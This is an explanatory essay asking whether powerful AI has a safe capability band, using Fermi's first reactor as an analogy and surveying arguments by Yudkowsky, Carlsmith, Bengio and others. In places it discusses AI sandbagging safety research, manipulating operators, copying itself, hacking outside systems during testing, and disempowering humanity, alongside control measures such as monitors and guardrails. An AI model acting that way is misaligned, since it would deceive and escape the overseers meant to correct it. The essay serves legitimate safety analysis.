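# Whether powerful AI systems have a safe operating band, and how one could be identified

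## What a safe operating band is: the case of the first nuclear reactor

A safe operating band is a range of some quantity within which a technology is useful and its risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. This quantity, which the operator can set, is called the operating variable. The technology becomes useful at the band's lower edge and unacceptably dangerous at its upper edge. Estimates of an upper edge are never exact, so a careful operator stays below the estimate by a distance called the margin.

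Nuclear reactors have a safe operating band. It is less than one percent wide in the variable that governs the reactor, and physicists calculated roughly where it lay before they built a machine that could enter it. People disagree about whether advanced AI has one too. Some think there is a level of ability at which AI systems do a great deal of valuable work but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, and that developers could find that level and stop there. Others reply that nobody knows how to find it in advance, or that AI may become dangerous before it becomes very useful. We examine the reactor in detail first because physicists can say where the edges of its band are and why.

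### How a chain reaction starts

On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at the University of Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Their reactor was a heap of graphite bricks and uranium lumps in a squash court under the stands of the university's stadium. They called it a pile, and it is now known as Chicago Pile-1. It was built by the Metallurgical Laboratory, whose main task was to design a way of producing plutonium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016).

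A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split. The split, or fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the pile, the graphite and its impurities absorb others, and the rest split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Cadmium absorbs neutrons strongly, so an operator lowers k by sliding a cadmium strip into the pile and raises it by pulling the strip out.

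If k is 0.9, a hundred fissions cause ninety more, those cause eighty-one, and the chain dies out after about a thousand in all. One starting fission leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, so new chains keep starting, and a pile with k below 1 settles at a steady level of activity proportional to 1/(1 − k). At k = 1 the formula breaks down, because each generation of fissions fully replaces the last. Above 1, each generation is larger than the last, so the activity grows exponentially instead of settling. For Fermi's purpose, k = 1 was the lower edge of the band, since a pile that cannot sustain its own reaction is no use for making power or plutonium.

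The difference was visible during the experiment. *The First Reactor* (U.S. Department of Energy, 1982), by Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell, recounts it from interviews with more than a dozen people who were there. Through the morning, Fermi had the last control rod pulled out in steps. At an early step, he pointed to the spot on the recorder's graph where the pen would stop, and it stopped there. In the afternoon, he ordered the rod out another foot and predicted a different result: "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." He then used a slide rule to check, minute by minute, that the proportional rate of rise stayed constant, which meant the growth was exponential.

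### Why the growth was slow enough to control

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) puts k at about 1.0006 with every cadmium strip out of the pile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone, describe the reaction in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings.

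The records disagree about these figures. Fermi wrote that the intensity doubled about every minute, but also that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Physicists usually use that phrase for the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, which would make the doubling time about 83 seconds. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, took it to mean the doubling time, and the two-minute figure may come from him. The 28 minutes are the interval from 3:25 to 3:53 p.m., but Herbert Anderson, who helped to build the pile, later corrected the start to 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) says the pile was critical for only 4.5 minutes. The figure of 16,000 is therefore best read as a worked example. The doubling time of one to two minutes is better established,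 and is what matters for control.

This pace is surprisingly slow for a nuclear reaction because not all neutrons appear at once. Most, called prompt neutrons, leave the splitting nucleus almost instantly, but a few come out of the fragments later. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993), a page from a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook, gives the delayed share for uranium-235 as 0.65 percent, in six groups with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute.

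A short calculation shows how much that small share does. Take first an imaginary pile in which every neutron is prompt. If one generation of neutrons lasts ℓ seconds and each generation is k times the size of the last, the time T in which the reaction grows by a factor of about 2.7, called the reactor period, is

T = ℓ / (k − 1)

and the doubling time is 0.69 of T. Measurements in Fermi's report allow a rough estimate of ℓ for his pile. Slow neutrons travel at about 2.2 kilometres a second, and in a block of the pile's better graphite, with no uranium present, one would wander for about 11 thousandths of a second before the graphite absorbed it. In the pile the uranium took about 87 percent of the slow neutrons and left the graphite 13 percent, which shortens the average wait to 13 percent of that figure, or about 1.5 thousandths of a second. At k = 1.0006 the period is then 0.0015 / 0.0006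 = 2.5 seconds, and the reaction doubles every 1.7 seconds. The 14 doublings would have taken 24 seconds instead of 28 minutes. (A reactor that uses water in place of graphite has shorter generations still. The U.S. Department of Energy handbook has them at a ten-thousandth of a second or less, and at the same k such a reactor would double in about a tenth of a second.)

Now put the delayed neutrons back. The standard simplification treats the six groups as a single one, with share β and average delay τ. For k − 1 well below β,

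T ≈ ℓ / (k − 1) + τ(β − (k − 1)) / (k − 1)

Here β is 0.0065, and weighting the handbook's half-lives by the size of each group gives a τ of about 12.9 seconds. The first term is again 2.5 seconds and the second is 127, for a period of about 130 seconds. The doubling time is therefore about 90 seconds, between the one minute in Fermi's report and the two minutes in the popular account. The delayed neutrons, about one in 150, slow the reaction roughly fiftyfold.

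### What happens at the upper edge

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction's growth only while the chain needs them to keep going. At a higher k, called prompt criticality, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the chain, and above that point the reaction grows without waiting for the delayed ones. Prompt criticality occurs when k exceeds 1 by about the delayed share. For uranium-235 that is a k of about 1.0065, because 1.0065 times the prompt share, 0.9935, is about 1.

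The delayed neutrons create the band. Without them, the two edges would coincide at k = 1, and a reactor would run away as soon as k exceeded 1. The width of the band also depends on the physical properties of the fuel. The same handbook gives a delayed share of 0.0021 for plutonium-239, which makes its band about a third as wide as that of uranium-235.

Passing prompt criticality in a reactor causes a power surge that can destroy the reactor, but not with the yield of an atomic bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the 0.65 percent as the margin between a reactor and "a nuclear explosion", which could mislead readers on this point. An imagined surprise in If Anyone Builds It lifts the pile's k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can react. With the generation time above, the power would then double about every 0.08 seconds, and in two seconds half a watt would become tens of megawatts if nothing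 intervened. In practice the fuel heats up, which in many designs lowers k, and if that is not enough, the fuel melts or bursts and the pile loses the shape that sustained the reaction. The result can be a violent blast of steam or gas, a fire and a release of radioactive material, as some reactor accidents have shown. A bomb needs nearly pure fissile metal and fast neutrons, with generations about a hundred-millionth of a second long, so that a large part of the fuel splits before the metal can fly apart. Yudkowsky and Soares's description elsewhere on the same page, of graphite on fire and uranium melted into slag, is closer to the real danger.

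Fermi's team ran the pile at k = 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from 1 to the edge by the modern value for the delayed share of neutrons. The team did not have that value. Smyth quotes an experiment from May 1942, seven months before the pile ran, in which Snell, Nedzel and Ibser bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons from a cyclotron, shut the beam off, and filmed a counter as it recorded the delayed neutrons. They estimated the delayed share at 1.0 percent, plus or minus 0.2. This is about one and a half times the modern value for uranium-235, which falls outside their stated error. Anyone who had relied on their estimate and gone to k = 1.009 would have passed the edge, but Fermi's team stayed far enough below it that the error did no harm.

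The margin was also built into the pile. The plan was for a full sphere of about 75 layers, but when measurements showed that k would reach 1 at around the 56th, the builders stopped at the 57th. The pile therefore could not reach the upper edge however anyone handled the rods, short of some unforeseen effect. Retellings tend to omit this: Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, write that Fermi reached 1.0006 and chose not to have the rod pulled out further, but 1.0006 was the value with all the cadmium out, so pulling further would have added nothing.

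### What made this band possible to find

Four features of the case let the physicists locate the band. They were enough for this reactor, but this is only one success, and another technology might require fewer features or entirely different ones.

The risk of a runaway reaction depended on a single variable, k. The purity of the graphite, the shape of the pile and the position of the cadmium affected that risk only by changing k. Atmospheric pressure also affected k, and Fermi noted that an operator had to move a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to offset changes in pressure. Other dangers, such as radiation exposure, depended on the reactor's power, and a reactor can stay at k = 1 at any power. When the team ran the pile at 200 watts ten days later, it went no higher because of the radiation reaching people in and around the building.

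A theory predicted the edges of the band. The team measured k for each kind of uranium and graphite lattice in small test piles, and Smyth reports values of 1.07 for the metal and 1.04 and 1.03 for the oxide. From these, the team calculated how large a working pile had to be. The pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, and Fermi concluded that the test piles had given values of k that were too low by 0.003 or 0.004. That error was about half the width of the band, which was 0.0065. Theory alone would not have put the pile safely inside the band, but the team knew from theory that there were two edges, roughly where they were, and which quantity to watch as the pile grew.

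Fermi's team could measure k while the reactor was still within its safe range. Below k = 1, the steady level of activity rises as 1/(1 − k), so an ordinary neutron counter can show how far the reactor is from criticality. The team plotted these readings as they added layers to predict which layer would make the reactor critical. Above k = 1, the doubling time shows how far k has risen past 1. It was about four hours with one rod a centimetre from its critical position, and about a minute with all the cadmium out. Halfway to prompt criticality, it would be about five seconds, calculated using the handbook's six groups of delayed neutrons. An operator who moves in small steps therefore has warning of the upper edge well before reaching it.

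The controls acted faster than the reaction grew. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to bring the pile below critical, and the automatic safety rods went in within about two seconds, while the reaction took a minute or more to double. As a backup, Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding back an emergency rod, and three men on a platform had cadmium solution to pour over the bricks. These safeguards would have been of little use beyond prompt criticality, because the reaction would have grown too much in two seconds. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a declassified report on deliberately exceeding prompt criticality, notes that the reactors built until then had always depended partly on delayed neutrons, which made them easy to control.

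### The bricks that nobody understands

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of the first reactor to contrast it with AI. In their account, the pile had no containment building and no inspectors. High school dropouts waiting to be drafted stacked the bricks, and James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, is said to have turned white when he heard where the pile was. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no disaster followed because Fermi understood what he was doing, and that without that understanding, no number of rulebooks or certified brick-stackers would have helped. They acknowledge that he could have been wrong, and cite the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, in which physicists who knew their field well missed a reaction and got three times the expected yield.

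Yudkowsky and Soares are right on the main point, though the contrast is a little overdrawn. Chicago Pile-1 had layers of safeguards, some automatic and some improvised, and on the morning of the experiment one of the automatic rods slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low. But without the theory of the chain reaction, nobody could have designed those safeguards, because nobody could have known to insert cadmium or that two seconds was fast enough.

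They then imagine the same bricks in a world without a Fermi, where people know only that the heap gets warmer as it grows, and write a dialogue between two characters named after Galileo's. Salviati thinks the bricks' jump in power when brought together is characteristic of a self-reinforcing process, and that mathematical models of such processes tend to explode if pushed far enough. Simplicio answers that every real process eventually reaches a limit, so the bricks must be harmless. Salviati replies that the limit need not be low, since a bullet also has a maximum speed and still pierces skin.

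Simplicio now argues that scientists cannot agree on where the threshold is, and says he would stop if there were a consensus that a few more bricks were dangerous. Salviati replies that if leading scientists think a lethal explosion is a serious possibility and cannot calculate where it starts, that is a reason for more worry. He says a full understanding might reveal a narrow band in which people could draw energy safely, with fewer bricks being useless and more being lethal. Until someone has that understanding, he thinks people should work out the science without touching the bricks.

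Yudkowsky and Soares believe AI is in this position now. They think people are "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. They also expect the present path to lead, at some unknown point, to an outcome far worse than an irradiated Chicago.

The dialogue answers Simplicio's two arguments well, and people make both of them about AI. The existence of a limit somewhere is not evidence of safety, and neither is disagreement over where the danger starts. As an argument about AI, the dialogue has two gaps. The first is that it assumes AI is like the bricks, a process that feeds on itself. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, could be such a process, but finding out whether it would run away or fizzle requires studying AI research, not uranium. The second gap is that Simplicio never makes his best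 reply, which is that one can add bricks one at a time and watch the counter. In the real pile, that would have worked for quite a while even without a theory, because the readings climb steeply as the pile approaches the lower edge of the band, and the doubling time shrinks as it approaches the upper edge. Salviati could answer that an experimenter without a theory has no grounds to expect such warnings and cannot know how small a step is small enough. That also seems right, but the question then becomes whether AI gives warnings, which measurement can at least partly answer.

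Salviati concedes that the bricks have a safe band, but he objects that people are stacking them without knowing where it is.

### How developers build and test an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its developer makes it in two stages. In pretraining, a very large network of adjustable numbers is given an enormous body of text and other data, and predicts each next piece from what came before. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The average error is called log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills with further training, for instance on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, or problems whose solutions a program can check. The developer chooses the data, the size of the network and the amount of computation, but doesn't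 write the model's abilities in by hand, and so has to find out after training what the model can do.

Evaluators test what a model can do by giving it exam questions, programming jobs, practice computer networks to break into, or questions about dangerous pathogens, and scoring the results. They also try to bring out the most the model can do by giving it better instructions, software tools or extra training. This is called elicitation, and tests with little of it underestimate a capable model.

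Some developers and regulators tie these results to capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold might be, for example, the level at which a model could give a person with little training substantial help in making a biological weapon. These thresholds are the closest equivalent in AI to a limit set below the upper edge of the operating band. Fermi's limit was a value of k, which he could set with a strip of cadmium and read off a counter, and he had a physical theory of what would happen above it. A capability threshold is instead a description of an ability that people judged would make a model dangerous.

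## Is there room between useful and dangerous?

In a reactor, delayed neutrons separate the two edges of the operating band. Nothing guarantees a similar gap for AI. If the abilities that make an AI system valuable emerge at the same time as those that make it catastrophic, or later, the system has no safe operating band.

People who disagree about whether the gap exists often mean different things by "useful". Some mean curing diseases or writing software. Others think the only usefulness that matters is the ability to end the danger from all other AI systems, a much higher bar.

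### The case that nothing safe is strong enough

Yudkowsky sets the higher bar in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists the reasons he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people in every area, to kill everyone. He argues that a cautious developer can always build something weak and harmless, such as a sponge, but within months or a few years a less cautious developer will build something lethal, and the sponge won't prevent it. So somebody has to carry out what he calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He offers this as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, and doesn't recommend doing it.

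He argues that an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could not do such a thing. People can't perform a pivotal act now, partly because they face opponents about as able as themselves, so an AI that performed one would have to work out things people are nowhere near working out. It would also have to succeed in situations unlike its training, because it couldn't learn a task like burning all the GPUs by failing a thousand times first. Abilities that general also apply to other tasks, just as a system that can drive a red car can drive a blue one.

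Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, was too small to run away. Yudkowsky thinks a decisive AI can't be safe in that way. He compares it to a reactor core that melts down unless its operators maintain the properties that keep it stable. An AI could still in principle be both powerful and safe, but its safety would have to come from its design, and people would have to get the design right on the first try that matters. He doesn't demand near-certainty of safety, and says he would accept a decisive AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

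Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to milder proposals in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, another web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Senior figures in AI once suggested to them that a very persuasive AI, without robots or a laboratory, could talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI development. They dislike the idea on ethical grounds, but they also think it fails technically, because a leader who saw a colleague's opinions change completely after meeting the AI would refuse to meet it. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict in detail how people react and steer them somewhere they didn't want to go, and it could use the same skill on its operators. They say people can already make good arguments for a ban, so the AI would be needed only if persuading politicians took something stronger, which would be dangerous.

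They also consider an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs, which a simple trusted program then checks. This looks much safer, but they ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building something lethal. "I am safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, and anyone who knew how to turn it into one could probably design a safe AI directly. A worldwide ban on every other kind of AI might work, but the protection would then come from the ban rather than the proofs. They suspect that people picture the AI as narrow when they think about its risks and as nearly unlimited when they think about its benefits. They contrast Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but changed little outside chess, with ChatGPT, which made people expect an economic upheaval because it was general.

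This argument leaves out work that is valuable and well understood but doesn't get done because people lack the time. For example, engineers can prove that a small program is free of certain faults, but they can't do this for most of the world's software. An AI that did would need patience and competence more than superhuman insight. Yudkowsky could reply that secure software doesn't stop a rival from building a lethal AI, which is a good reply if a single act has to be enough to prevent that.

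### Many small uses instead of one decisive act

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* (2025) that a very large number of modest improvements by many different people and systems could add up to the same protection as a single act. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". AI could help test other AI systems, secure computer networks, watch for AIs acting without permission, forecast risks, and design ways for rival countries to check that each is keeping an agreement. Above all, he hopes it could do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

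His "sweet spot" is the range in which AI systems can radically improve our ability to make AI safe, assess its risks and hold back its development, but can't disempower humanity given the precautions in place. The upper limit of this range depends on those precautions. A model that could take over by exploiting today's poorly secured computers might fail against better-secured ones, so useful work by AI systems within the sweet spot can raise the limit. Reactor operators can't widen their safe range this way, because the fuel determines what fraction of neutrons is delayed.

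The same clause makes the upper edge hard to estimate. A reader who replied to Carlsmith pointed out that a company that did everything right might be able to safely deploy a far more capable AI than it can with its actual staff and habits. If so, an upper edge calculated by assuming the company does everything right would be too high.

Carlsmith is not confident that the sweet spot exists, and he lists several ways that relying on it could fail. By the time AI can help enough with safety, it may already be able to take over. The range may also be too narrow for the speed of progress. If the leading developer would cross it in three months, people have only that long to use the AI's help, unless they slow down. Even with enough time, they may not get good safety work, because they can't tell good alignment research from bad or because an AI that seeks power does the work badly on purpose.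 He also worries that AI may learn to speed up AI development well before it learns to make AI safe.

If people can pause AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for pausing in the sweet spot, where they would get the most help from AI during the pause. He admits that a plan to rush towards danger and stop at the last moment invites scepticism. He calls the region above the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people are relying on them not to. Yudkowsky thinks anything decisive happens in that zone.

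### Capabilities that come apart

Both of them often write as if AI had a single level of capability. *Bounded AI might be viable* (2025), which Mateusz wrote at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, instead describes a space with one dimension for each capability. One boundary marks the combinations that deliver a large part of the benefits of superintelligence, and another marks those that bring a risk of catastrophe. The "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" lies between them, and Mateusz conjectures that systems that stay inside it can provide the key benefits. Such systems would be very good at some things and poor at others.

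With only two capabilities, the zone is an area on a graph. Suppose one axis measures skill in chemistry and the other measures the skills a system would need to escape human control, such as hacking and persuasion. To use invented numbers, suppose the system becomes useful, by finding valuable drugs, when its chemistry score reaches 6, and becomes dangerous when its two scores add up to 10. If the scores rise together, the system becomes dangerous when both reach 5, before it is useful, so there is no safe operating band. If training holds the second score at 2, the system is both useful and safe from a chemistry score of 6 until it reaches 8.

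Mateusz's own example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It has to understand the literature, use research tools, turn what it reads into a chemical search, and design and troubleshoot experiments. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, or have enough computer engineering skill to copy itself elsewhere. A trusted person or a non-AI program would check every experiment before the assistant ran it.

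These prohibitions deal with an assistant that slips out of control, but they do much less to stop a person from using it to develop poisons, because the chemistry is largely the same as for medicines. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the abilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that cause great damage, and he counts medical research as one. His example of an AI software engineer is harder still, because it must write good software but be unable to plant a deliberate weakness in it. That looks like Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, since it is difficult to see how anyone could learn the first skill without learning most of the second.

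There is some evidence that AI systems can have some capabilities without others, but it is mixed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has helped biologists a great deal but can't take over anything. Mateusz also points to general models of early 2025, including one that answered doctoral-level science questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Models have improved a lot since then, and gaps that training leaves unintentionally may also close without anyone intending it. He notes that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, although someone with dyscalculia can struggle with numbers and be able in everything else.

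He leaves open whether the zone exists, how big it is, what shape it has, and how anyone would measure it. He also asks how stable it is, since a system could cross the upper boundary as it learns or when somebody connects it to new tools. As a second defence, he wants operators to be able to interrupt a system before its effects become unacceptable. He thinks they could probably still interrupt systems somewhat above the safe limit, which would give them a margin for error.

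Mateusz excludes fully automated alignment research from the zone, because the possible damage is large and people understand the field too poorly to bound it, though he allows some subtasks. Carlsmith values this use most, so although both hope for a band, they would include different work in it.

### A limit on the kind of system

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose restricting an AI's goals and actions rather than its capability. They argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) that a dangerous AI agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others, and that removing any one of these removes most of the risk of losing control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep its intelligence but have no goals and only state probabilities.

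One part of the system that Bengio and colleagues propose would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data well. If two equally good theories disagreed about whether an action was harmful, the system would report a substantial risk instead of settling on one of them. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because each question has one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, and more computation brings the answer closer to it. If they are right, keeping this kind of system safe requires limiting its agency but not its capability.

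Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version. Their training data would record most text as "someone wrote X" instead of as X, so that the system learns to explain what people say and not to imitate it. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects in the world. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that

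chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They group possible predictors by how well each fits the data. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a thousand. They argue that R is tiny because a catastrophe would take many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in training favours harm. The bound is only as reliable as those two arguments. The design is also unfinished, because they state what the relabelling of text must achieve but don't give a complete method for it.

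The proof doesn't cover misuse, or agents that people build around the predictor. This is a serious limit, because turning the predictor into an agent is easy. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent with some goal would do next, and then do it. They proposed using another copy of the system as a guardrail that blocks any answer whose estimated probability of harm is above a set threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, so the approach again relies on a numerical limit. The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so it has to improve as frontier systems do. *AI Safety* (2026) adds independent verification and operational controls around the Scientist AI, because it treats a trustworthy predictor as one component of a safe system.

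A predictor doesn't stop rivals from building agents either. Bengio and colleagues hope that a safe way to get many of the benefits would make an international agreement easier to reach. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply, as they do about the theorem prover, that the protection comes from the agreement. But if the predictor made that agreement easier to reach, it would still have helped.

### Danger that falls again, and danger that depends on use

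Beyond some point, more capability might also bring less danger. In *Safety tax functions* (2024), Cotton-Barratt describes how the "safety tax", the share of resources that has to go into safety to keep a technology acceptably safe, could change with capability. The tax rises to a peak and then falls if a problem only has to be solved once, but it settles at a lasting level if the problem persists for as long as developers use the technology. How hard it is to get everyone to devote enough resources to safety depends on how high the peak is, how suddenly it comes and how long it lasts.

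Cotton-Barratt's curves allow for a second safe range above the dangerous one. Developers would have to pass through the dangerous range to reach it, and Yudkowsky expects the first mistake there to be the last. The curves illustrate possibilities and are not measurements of AI, so there is no good basis for planning on a second safe range without some evidence that the safety tax falls.

The tax might also fall on only a few tasks. Ozzie Gooen suggests in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) that developers could reserve expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost twenty times as much as an ordinary one and did 1 percent of the work, the total cost would rise by only 19 percent. This works if the danger lies in the task, but less well if the cheaper agents doing the other 99 percent could themselves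 cause a catastrophe.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that danger depends on a system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than on the model itself. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think people can keep capable systems from getting much power. Operators can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Their precedents include reactor control, where people run the plant and automatic tools handle whatever is too fast for them. For catastrophic risks, they want policy to aim mainly at resilience, so that society can absorb unforeseen failures.

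Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous uses to spread slowly. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind. Generative AI had reached 40 percent of American adults by August 2024, but it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If they are right, the upper edge of the safe band depends on the setting as well as the model, so the same model could be safe in one setting and dangerous in another, and people would have years to adjust those settings.

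Their view depends on people deciding how much power AI gets. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If that is wrong, AI could persuade the people in charge to give it more power. They also leave military AI out of the analysis. They place the risk mainly in deployment, but in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during testing. Recursive self-improvement would also take place inside the companies that build AI, where the slowness of hospitals and transport regulators offers little protection.

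### What each side has to assume

In the invented drug example, suppose the second score always rises by a fixed fraction of the first. If a useful system has to reach 6 in chemistry, it stays below the danger line only if that fraction is under two thirds. If it has to reach 9, the fraction must be under one ninth. If it has to reach 10, there is no safe band, even if the second score doesn't rise at all.

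The arguments over what AI must achieve and how far its capabilities can be separated have to be settled together. Yudkowsky sets a very high bar and thinks capabilities are hard to separate, and either assumption alone would leave little room. Mateusz also sets a high bar, a large part of the benefits of superintelligence, so he needs a lot of separation. Carlsmith needs less because he asks less of any single use and hopes to raise the level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous, but he needs many small uses to add up before frontier AI becomes more capable. For drug discovery and much other science, the examples suggest there is some room. Nobody has described an AI that could stop every other developer but would be too weak to be dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that vague proposals hide this.

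A safe band could still exist if governments restrained other developers by law and treaty, because AI would not have to restrain them. An AI system would then only have to be useful in the ordinary sense, which would weaken much of the argument against a band. But something still has to restrain developers, and a band that exists only while everyone observes a limit doesn't help a developer whose rivals ignore it.

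Today's general AI systems are useful to many people and have not caused a catastrophe, so generality by itself is not the danger. This is evidence against the view that safe AI must be useless, but not against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects weak systems to be harmless. The record also doesn't show how capable a system can become before it is no longer safe. There may have been no catastrophe because the models are too weak to cause one, because safeguards have prevented it, or because nobody has yet tried hard enough to cause one. A more capable model could be safe if safeguards are the reason, but lethal if the reason is that current models are too weak.

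## Choosing what to measure the band in

Fermi kept his pile inside its band by watching and adjusting a single number, k. To be used the same way, an operating variable for AI would have to track the hazard, be measurable before the danger point, be comparable across developers, and be something each developer can set. People have proposed several candidates, but none has all four properties.

### Training compute

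Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens in the training data and N is the number of adjustable numbers, or weights, that the network uses on each token. (A token is the unit of text that a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one.) Each weight costs one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and about four more operations when the training algorithm works out the correction. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, uses 48.9 billion weights on each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.67 × 10²⁴ operations.

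A developer chooses how much compute to use before training starts, and everyone can calculate the figure the same way. Regulators have used training compute because no other candidate does as well on these points. Toh and Jain (2026) cite two examples in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

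But compute is a poor measure of the hazard, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a run of 1.58 × 10²³ operations by Magic, a small AI company. The model predicted unseen code as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, and unseen research papers almost as well, with about a sixtieth of the compute. A run ten times larger beat every open model in the comparison on code, papers and mathematics, and used only a sixth of the EU's threshold. Magic produced these figures itself, on test texts that it chose. If they are right, and if Magic's estimated reduction in compute of roughly fifty-fold holds for larger runs, 10²⁵ operations with its methods would achieve as much as 5 × 10²⁶ with DeepSeek's.

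A regulator could respond by moving the limit. The essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes an agency that could lower a legal cap on computation to make up for better algorithms. The agency would have to find out about those algorithms, which companies often keep secret, and act quickly. Magic estimates that it made its methods about 500 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, although part of that gain was catching up with competitors. Toh and Jain conclude that a large training run should be enough to put a model under stricter rules, but a small one should not be enough to exempt it.

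Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and they solve harder problems when they can reason for longer. Predicting a token takes about two operations for each weight used, so a million tokens of reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Pro take about 10¹⁷ operations, or one hundred-millionth of what its training took. A user can therefore make a model considerably more capable with an amount of computation that is negligible next to a training threshold.

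### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026). He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, and he published OpenAI's own figures, which companies normally keep to themselves. For a test text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Suppose that a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. The three errors are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61, which average 0.80, and the perplexity is 2.2. The model was about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.2 equally likely options.

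The conversions below assume that Pachocki uses natural logarithms, as most developers do. The last column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
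| OpenAI's model when open mathematics problems began to fall | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The last row lies around a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss. As far as anyone knows, this is a coincidence, and no theory gives that value any special meaning. In a reactor, by contrast, something physical changes at k = 1 and again at about 1.0065.

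Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that everything afterwards, such as instructions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, draws out particular ones. At 0.99, OpenAI had a model that could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91, it had one that could reason usefully in written steps, an ability developers later trained into today's "reasoning models". Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki says nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which figure. He also argues that this measure will outlast individual tests, because models had largely mastered GPT-3-era tests by the time of GPT-4.

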